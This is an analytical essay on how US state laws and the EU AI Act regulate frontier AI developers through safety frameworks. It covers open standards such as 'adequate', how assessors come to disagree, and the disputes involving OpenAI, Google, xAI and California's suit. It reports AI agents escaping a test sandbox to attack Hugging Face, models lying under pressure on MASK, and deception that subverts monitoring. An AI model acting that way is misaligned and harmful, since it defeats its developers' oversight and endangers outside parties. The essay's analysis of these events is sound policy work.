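# Judging Whether AI Developers' Safety Practices Are Good Enough: Subjectivity in Practice-Based Regulation

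## What does it mean to regulate AI developers by their safety practices?

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For some years the larger ones have tested their models for dangerous abilities before release, protected the models' parameters (their weights) from theft, and monitored how customers use the models. These are safety practices, meaning things a developer does to reduce risk. Until recently they were voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require the biggest developers to adopt safety practices and follow them, and the European Union has similar requirements in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

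Practice-based regulation legally requires a company to carry out safety practices, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. The more familiar alternative is to penalise harm after it occurs.

Practice-based regulation centres mostly on the safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes which risks it tracks, what it will do about them and when. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the first of the state laws, defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A typical entry pairs a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, with the safeguards the developer promises once a model reaches it. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a capable model from causing harm, whether through misuse or through its own behaviour. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen,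 the developer might promise to filter its answers and secure its weights.

The state and EU laws use different thresholds to decide which companies they cover. The three states count a company as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they impose the heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the states', and European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations (DLA Piper, 2025).

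### Why look at practices at all?

The state laws target "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word.

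Under liability, a company does as it likes and pays if that sort of harm occurs. This works tolerably for car crashes because there are enough of them for insurers to learn which drivers are dangerous and charge accordingly. Rare disasters don't give insurers enough cases to learn from. If a careless developer runs a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one runs a 1 in 1,000 chance, the careless developer has about a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, and the careful one about 99.5%. Five years without a catastrophe should therefore barely change anyone's opinion about which developer is careful.

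A disaster that kills tens of thousands of people could also produce damages larger than the developer is worth. Because a company can lose only what it owns, it has no financial reason to worry about the excess. Some harms also have no remedy, since a court can award money to the survivors of an epidemic but can't undo the release of the pathogen.

One attraction of liability is that nobody in government has to decide in advance what good safety work looks like. The developer, which knows its own models best, chooses its own precautions. But this mostly postpones the judgement, since a court in a negligence case must still decide whether the company took reasonable care. California came close to combining the two approaches in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the bill's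 final form would have required developers to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a breach of that duty caused critical harms.

A legislature could instead regulate the models themselves, by forbidding or licensing any model above a certain size or with a certain dangerous property. Size is easy to write into a statute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan explain well why it is a poor target. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and longer "thinking" about each query rather than the far bigger training run many observers had expected. Its smaller sibling o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold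 of 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the computing used to produce synthetic training data, or used in a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and the Act does not specify either.

Targeting models' dangerous properties directly would be better in principle, but researchers still dispute which properties matter and how to measure them, and a property may first emerge in the middle of training, when it is hardest to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to the company and cover its activities as a whole, including those unrelated to any model's properties, such as guarding against insiders who might sabotage critical systems. American regulators have long treated banks and insurers this way. The states partly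 took this approach by combining a computing threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company.

Another reason to start with practices is that governments don't yet know enough to do much else. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead, calls this an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench useless policies, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. On this account, SB 53 is partly a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the claims.

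All of this seems right to me as far as it goes, or would to most people who accept that the risks are real.

Safety practices are only a proxy for safety. A developer can cause a disaster despite following its entire framework, or avoid one by luck after neglecting half of it. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the practices are any good, and how much discretion that person has depends on how the duty is worded.

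### Rules and open standards

A rule is a requirement that an assessor can check with little judgement. For example, under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. An assessor can check the 30-day deadline by comparing dates. An open standard is a requirement phrased with a word such as "reasonable", "adequate" or "appropriate", which somebody must interpret in each case.

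Rules and standards often appear in the same sentence of a law. The 30-day deadline is a rule, but "material" is an open standard, and the deadline never starts for a developer that considers its change immaterial. Incident reporting requirements also combine the two. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. Illinois gives it 72 hours from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, and New York's wording is nearly the same. The shorter deadline is probably stricter, but lawyers can argue about when it begins.

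Rules are easier to apply evenly, but they are also easier to satisfy without making anything safer, which is why lawmakers keep disagreeing over how many to write. The state laws set rules for paperwork and deadlines but leave the safeguards themselves almost entirely open.

### One promise, three questions

A safety framework might contain the hypothetical commitment "We will deploy adequate filters against biological misuse." An assessor can ask whether the practice is in place (existence), whether it runs as described (operation) and whether it is good enough (adequacy).

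An assessor checking whether a developer deploys filters has to decide what "filters" and "deploy" mean before she can say yes or no. Suppose an engineer shows her a second, smaller model that reads each user's request and is meant to block the dangerous ones. It might cover only the public chatbot, while business customers or the company's own staff use the same model without it. It might also be running in a trial mode that records suspicious requests but doesn't block them. Another developer might have no separate filter and claim that training the model itself to refuse counts as one. An assessor with access can settle most of these points in an afternoon.

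To check whether the filter operates as described, the assessor can look through logs for periods when it was down, check who has an exemption, and send it test requests. But the hypothetical promise describes almost nothing about how the filter should perform. If she sends 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter blocks 970, she can't tell from the promise whether it failed 30 times or is working normally. If the framework had promised to block at least 95% of a named set of requests, she could test the filter on that set and compare the result with the threshold. Without such a threshold, she must first work out what the developer meant, and the developer has an interest in suggesting a lenient interpretation.

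Judging whether a safety practice is adequate takes more than numbers. Suppose a filter blocks 97% of requests. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. A trick that works once will probably work again, which helps the attacker, but the developer may ban the account after the fifth try. The true figure could therefore be higher or much lower than 95%, and the assessor needs to know about much besides the filter, including account bans.

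She also needs to know how much someone gains from a successful attempt. One answer that gets past the filter may be something from an undergraduate textbook. SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a dispute about the filter can turn into a dispute about what is already public. She must also weigh the harm done by a stricter filter, which will turn away people working on vaccines.

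The assessor then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. To call the filter adequate, she has to compare that estimate with a risk tolerance, the greatest residual risk that the developer or the regulator will accept. Neither the invented promise nor any of the three state laws contains such a figure. The thresholds in a framework are, in SB 53's words, those "used by the large frontier developer".

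### Where competent assessors part ways

Two assessors can examine the same filter, both do careful work, and come back with opposite verdicts. Three different things might have happened.

They may have read "adequate" differently, one taking it to mean as good as what other developers have and the other taking it to mean that a determined attacker would fail. They might agree completely about the filter and only think they disagree. In principle, someone with authority can easily fix vague wording by writing down what the term means.

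They may instead agree on what "adequate" means but interpret thin evidence differently. Both think an adequate filter must stop a determined attacker, and both have seen the 97% figure. One thinks it is a fair guide to what real attackers would achieve, while the other thinks the test requests were too easy. Giving the model to real would-be attackers and seeing what they build would settle the question, but no one has run that experiment. The remedy for this kind of disagreement is better evidence, as far as anyone can get it.

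Finally, the assessors may agree on the words and the evidence but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose both estimate that, with this filter, the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. The first assessor accepts this risk because millions of people use the technology. The second doesn't consider a remote chance of a massacre equivalent to one ordinary death, and wants the filter tightened. Neither is mistaken; they have different risk tolerances, and no definition or test will resolve their disagreement. Somebody has to choose how much risk to accept, and it's far from obvious that an assessor should.

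Vague standards, thin evidence and differing tolerance for risk are hard to separate in practice. "Adequate" is vague partly because the people who wrote it didn't want to state how much risk they would tolerate, and when evidence is thin, an assessor who tolerates little risk can easily convince herself that the risk is high. Researchers who study assessors in other fields measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often people who examine the same thing independently reach the same verdict. Low agreement doesn't show why assessors differ, and even assessors who agree may all have missed the same problem.

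### Four regimes and their operative words

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three American state laws as sharing a core template, which California wrote and the other two states adopted. The laws differ in a few words, in how they are enforced and in their dates. The European rules have a different starting point.

| Regime | Words that need interpreting | Who writes the practice | Who judges it | From when | Highest fine |
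|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "adequacy of mitigations"; "materially false or misleading" | The developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | "describes in detail"; "adequacy of mitigations" | The developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues; a state office can make rules | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
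| Illinois, SB 315 | "substantially complied"; "material deviations" | The developer | A private auditor every year; a court, if the Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act Article 55 and Code of Practice | "adequate level of cybersecurity protection"; "appropriate" mitigations; "acceptable" risks | The developer, within a code that independent experts drafted | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

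#### California

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The bill put into law the recommendations of a group of experts he had convened after vetoing SB 1047. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the enacted text does not include them.

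A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, from setting capability thresholds to securing weights to handling incidents. One of the ten is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" before deciding to deploy a model. The developer must therefore explain how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate, though the Act doesn't require them to be adequate. The legislators did write that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they put this in the introductory findings, where it creates no duty.

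The Attorney General can sue a developer on four grounds: failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document", making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. The false-statement ground has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a company that honestly believed it was following its framework but wasn't.

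The phrase "compliant document" might matter more than it appears to. A framework that covered biological risk in a single sentence would arguably fail to describe the developer's approach, and the Attorney General could say so. How much detail a framework needs is an open question, but it concerns only the quality of the description, so a detailed account of a weak safeguard would pass.

SB 53 creates no inspectorate. The state gets its information from the published documents, incident reports, employees, and summaries of risk from internal use. Developers send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation. Those employees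 may well be the best source anyone outside the company has on whether a safety practice exists and is carried out.

The maximum penalty of one million dollars is small for these companies. It is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest firm that qualifies as large, and much less for the rest. The legislators also did not say how to count violations. Counting a filter that was missing for a month as thirty breaches rather than one could matter more than the cap.

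Under the framework ground, developers can be punished only for breaking their promises. A promise to "block 99% of the requests in this test set" is easier to break, and to prove broken, than a promise to "deploy adequate filters". The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, although customers, employees and rival firms may push them to be precise. A company that regrets a precise promise can amend it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification in time.

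#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that replaced most of it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version legislators passed in June 2025 contained a true adequacy standard, which barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment dropped the standard instead of making it more specific, and adopted California's template.

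New York did not copy California's wording exactly. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amending bill, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, where California has only "describes" and "approaches". The changes give a New York court a firmer basis for finding a one-sentence entry unlawful, and "handles" suggests an account of what the company does, while "approaches" might allow a statement of philosophy. No court has adopted this reading yet, and the law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, the date that also appears in the consolidated text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

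Unlike California, New York also has an office, inside the Department of Financial Services, that can issue regulations. The office could use them to spell out what "in detail" requires. It is less clear whether it could also set minimum standards for the safeguards themselves. The bill allows rules "to implement" the Act, and its examples all concern information: details after an incident, sharing plans, and sending frameworks to the office. A regulation that set how good a biological filter must be would probably invite a lawsuit over whether the office had exceeded its powers. The office will have a budget, because large developers pay for it in proportionate shares.

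#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as its new feature. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That's fair, but it matters a good deal what the auditor verifies.

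Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section that contains the framework and transparency duties, and describes any "material deviations". Both phrases are open standards, applied to a framework that may already contain many others. An auditor might have to decide, for example, whether a company substantially complied with a promise to deploy adequate filters if the biological filter was down for nine days in a year. Accountants can rely on a century of convention to interpret "material", but auditors of AI developers will have to develop their own conventions.

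The auditor must also provide a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over the framework. This comes closer to a judgement of quality than anything in the California text. But it concerns how the developer keeps its commitments, and the auditor's recommendations are also about "ensuring compliance". An auditor who thought the company was faithfully following a reckless framework would not be required to say so in the report, though nothing forbids her from doing so.

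Illinois also lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements, if the state has designated it as substantially equivalent. Failing to meet the federal standard then counts as a violation of the Illinois Act, so Illinois courts may one day have to interpret standards written by the federal government.

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Unlike in California, the word "adequate" sets a legal requirement here, so a provider with inadequate cybersecurity has broken the law whatever its own framework promised.

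Cooley groups parts of the AI Act with California's and New York's laws as rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. This description fits many of the Act's documentation duties, but it understates Article 55, which also requires developers to address the risks they identify.

Article 55 is brief, so a Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it under the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, companies that sign commit to writing their own framework, stating in advance how they will decide whether a risk is "acceptable", justifying those criteria, and putting "appropriate" mitigations in place. They may go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A provider that doesn't sign must show the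 Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". This is the third use of "adequate", and the term is not defined any further here.

So a European developer still writes most of the practice and makes the first judgement about how much risk to tolerate. The difference is that the Commission can disagree. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to take further measures and, as a last resort, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. That is a hundred times the highest fine for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois.

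#### Following the framework, or having a good one

The invented filter shows how the four regimes differ. California, New York and Illinois hold a developer to its own framework and to honesty about it. The EU does the same for developers that sign the Code, and also assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer that promised a weak filter in its published framework, ran exactly that filter and described it truthfully would have a solid defence in the three states but a much weaker one in the EU.

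The promise in the example is different, though, because it contains the word "adequate". Once a company has written that word into its framework, complying with the framework means having an adequate filter, and a state attorney general can argue that a leaky one broke the promise. The developer will reply that "adequate" meant adequate in its own judgement. A court would have to choose between the two readings, and if it sided with the attorney general, it would be setting a safety standard that no legislature had enacted. A company that wanted to avoid this argument could delete the word and publish the shorter sentence with a justification within 30 days. The three states' laws would then not require its filter to meet any particular standard of quality, though Article 55 would still apply to the company in Europe.

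## What happened when developers were accused of breaking their own safety frameworks?

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, claimed that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them for this model. The group has made comparable accusations against Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The disputes were mostly about whether the company's promise covered the release at all, rather than about the meaning of words like "adequate".

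### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks models by how dangerous their abilities are, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said this was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), this meant OpenAI considered the model good enough at coding that it could facilitate significant cyber harm.

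Criminals might use a model like that, and the model might also do harm nobody asked for. The dispute concerned only the second risk. The framework provides for misalignment safeguards, which aim to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

The Midas Project read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model with high cyber capability. OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, so under its reading the framework did not require the safeguards.

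The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument about wording. OpenAI stated its extra condition, that high cyber risk must occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, in the safety report it published alongside the model. It presented this as a clarification of what the framework had always meant, and conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI could have cited the framework itself if it had clearly set both conditions.

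The safety report doesn't help OpenAI much either. In the introduction, OpenAI says it is "activating associated safeguards", but it later acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard, according to Gallagher, who wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. This is some evidence that the documents are clear, but all of them are prominent advocates for AI safety, and a judge might read the text differently.

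OpenAI's reading makes practical sense. A model that can find a security hole but loses track of its task after ten minutes has little opportunity to sabotage anything on its own, and someone designing the policy from scratch might well want both conditions. But that is a reason to write the framework differently, and SB 53 holds a developer to the framework it published. OpenAI could have published an amended version with a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

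Accepting OpenAI's reading wouldn't have ended the dispute, because someone would still have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it did not, citing the judgement of internal experts and "proxy evaluations", which test something measurable that should track the ability in question. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

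This objection is weaker than it sounds, because topping a benchmark means doing better than other models, and the best model available could still fall short of whatever OpenAI means by "long-range". But it's hard to be confident that a model lacks an ability that nobody can measure properly.

The outcome therefore depends largely on who gets the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI treated the safeguards as unnecessary because its tests hadn't shown autonomy. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't definitively rule it out. In a lawsuit, the attorney general would normally have to prove the violation, so a condition that nobody can measure would favour the company.

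Of the three questions an assessor can ask, the accusation concerned existence, meaning whether the misalignment safeguards were in place. But OpenAI's main defence was that it didn't need them, so learning more about the safeguards would have done little to resolve the disagreement. If the attorney general had sued, a court could have settled what the framework meant. OpenAI's good faith would not have been a complete defence, since SB 53 makes that exception only for statements. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one, and no public ruling has followed.

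Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve a dispute like this before a model is released. So OpenAI decided what its own promise meant, and it had already released the model when the dispute began. A company in that position needn't be acting in bad faith. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the safety policy that Anthropic has since loosened, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but it's easy to see how a company might.

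### Google and the Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. According to Gallagher, the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the ordinary model, had scored 31.1%. Google's framework commits the company to run evaluations whenever a model update includes "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

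The rise from under a third of the puzzles to more than five in six seems clearly material under the clause Gallagher quotes, which refers to performance in general and makes no exception for gains that come from longer thinking. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline, though, because the comparison sets a mode with extra thinking time against a model without it. Abstract puzzles are also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

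A Google spokesperson reportedly told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. This amounts to denying that there was a new model to evaluate, and it doesn't address the word "material". When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that they confirmed the launch was safe.

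A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the developer's description of a model and its test results. Gallagher thinks this suggests that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. But Gallagher infers this mainly from the timing, and Google could have prepared the two releases separately.

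Even if Google's first answer was accurate, it isn't obvious that a company should be able to reuse old evaluations just because the underlying model is the same. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how much a model can gain from longer thinking, and a more capable model could give more help to someone working with a pathogen whether the improvement came from new weights or more thinking time. California's SB 53 leaves room for the same argument. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and a court might have to decide whether a much stronger mode counts.

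The dispute was again about whether something existed, in this case the new evaluations, but it would have been much easier to settle than OpenAI's. Google said the additional tests had taken place. Someone with access to its records could have compared the test dates with the launch date and checked which model the engineers had tested. Google could also have published the results. The attorney general had the power to investigate, but no official is publicly known to have checked.

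Even that check would not have shown whether the evaluations were any good. An evaluation might consist of a month of expert testing or a few automated tests on the afternoon before launch. Both would count as "additional safety evaluations", so an outsider couldn't tell from the phrase which had been done.

### xAI and the honesty limit

xAI had made the kind of promise that ought to avoid these problems. Its framework of August 2025, which replaced a draft consisting largely of placeholders, set a limit on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt puts it under pressure to lie. As Gallagher describes the limit, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. An assessor would only have to run the test and compare two numbers.

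One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, with a MASK score of 71.9%.

Chance can't explain a gap of that size. If the benchmark had contained only 100 independent questions, the standard error would be √(0.719 × 0.281 / 100), or about 4.5 percentage points. That is how far the score would typically move if someone repeated the test with similar questions. The score would still be almost five standard errors above the limit, and a longer test would make that number larger.

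xAI didn't dispute the number, as Gallagher tells it. The company's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. There is something to this. People mostly ask a coding model for working programs, and they can often find out whether a program works by running it, whereas a chatbot's lie about medicine may go unnoticed.

Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with little supervision. This seems the stronger argument, because an agent that changes a company's software and then falsely reports what it changed could do more damage than a chatbot that lies in conversation. Gallagher also describes the limit as applying to "a model", with no exception for programming tools. xAI could have included such an exception in the framework, which it had published the week before.

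The safeguard existed, since there was a written limit and a test result to compare with it. The dispute was about whether the limit stopped a release when a model exceeded it. Because the limit was a number, it was easy to see that the score was too high, but the number didn't specify which models the limit covered.

The number was also little evidence that the limit was a good one. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a result just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" of 49%, presumably meaning that the model lied 49% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error would be about five points, so a result of 49% would be weak evidence that the true rate was below 50%. A longer test would reduce this uncertainty, but a model that lies 49% of the time is not much more trustworthy than one that lies 51% of the time, so an assessor could certify that xAI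 had kept within its limit without thinking the model was honest.

Nobody outside xAI had much power to settle the matter when it arose. SB 53 was not yet in force, and even if the EU's duties covered this model, the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. If xAI made a similar release in California now, it could be sued for breaking its framework, and it would presumably make the same argument about coding models to a judge.

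### The Hugging Face incident as a test of SB 53

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

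SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, even though a model escaping its developer's control is one of the dangers the law names. KQED gives two reasons: developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

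The lack of any reported death or injury rules out most of the law's categories, but the exclusion for evaluations is less clear-cut than KQED suggests. SB 53 also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts as a critical safety incident even without an injury, provided it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only to this category, and only when an evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the evaluation wasn't designed to test whether models would deceive the company running it.

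The lawyer would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not just gotten past a barrier, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about both, and no court has ruled on either.

Under SB 53, the attorney general could sue OpenAI if it promised particular controls on internal testing in its framework and failed to apply them, even if it had no duty to report the attack.

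State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. CalMatters reported that in November a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended requiring developers to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Of these two changes, only the wider definition would have mattered in July, because the deadline doesn't apply to incidents that fall outside the definition.

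### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, as described in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The cover of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws other than SB 53.

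The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both are much older than the AI industry. SB 53 could still be used indirectly, because California courts allow a plaintiff to treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice. But the state can also argue that OpenAI deceived the public or created a nuisance, and neither claim requires proof that OpenAI violated SB 53.

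The older laws also allow remedies that SB 53 doesn't mention. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists court orders to end the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities as defendants, so 80 violations by each would bring penalties of $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, and with a million misled customers the maximum would be $5 billion.

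#### Does a court have to judge the safeguards?

A court might be able to rule on some of the deception claims without deciding how much monitoring a developer ought to do. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out. Whether oversight was constant is mainly a question of how OpenAI operated, and a court can check the claim against the monitoring records. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

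Other alleged assurances are harder to check. The state says OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it had "appropriate safeguards". To decide whether that was misleading, a court must first define "appropriate". OpenAI could argue that it was expressing an opinion, and the state could argue that customers would naturally take the phrase as a claim that the safeguards worked.

The nuisance claim requires a judge to decide something close to whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, which SB 53 does not. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. To weigh the two, the court needs some estimate of the risk that remained with OpenAI's precautions in place. It must then decide whether the public should have to bear that risk for the knowledge gained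 from the tests.

At his press conference, Bonta compared AI to cars and toys and said the law was not to build or test dangerous things "without proper safeguards". The comparison made the law sound simple to apply. But engineers know a great deal about which precautions work in cars after more than a century of crashes, and there is no comparable record for testing AI agents that can hack.

The purpose of the tests also makes OpenAI's conduct harder to judge. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it experiments with its models. A developer has a good reason to do this, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to, and a dangerous model could then look harmless. It is more useful to ask whether OpenAI's containment and monitoring were strong enough for models it knew to be dangerous and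 was running without their usual restraints.

The attack proves that the containment failed, but not that a careful developer would have known beforehand that it would. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", relying partly on the alleged warning signs. If OpenAI's staff saw those signs and carried on, a court could find fault without working out exactly how strong the containment should have been. If the staff missed them, the court would have to decide how closely they should have been looking.

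OpenAI's description of the incident may help the state. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's lawyers could present this as an admission that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI could answer that it was describing what the attack had taught it, and that it shouldn't be penalised for learning from it.

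#### What counts as normal

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, complained to NPR that the state seemed to be singling the company out when all the major AI labs had identified the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. These similar failures are a reasonable defence if "adequate" means about as good as other developers' safeguards, but if it means good enough to protect outsiders, they suggest that several developers fall short.

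Four nonprofits took the latter view in a separate suit that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs argue that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems and that the companies "must be stopped". If a judge accepted that, ordering the companies to adopt a reliable method would make little sense. The remaining option would be to restrict the work itself, a much bigger request than better monitoring at one company.

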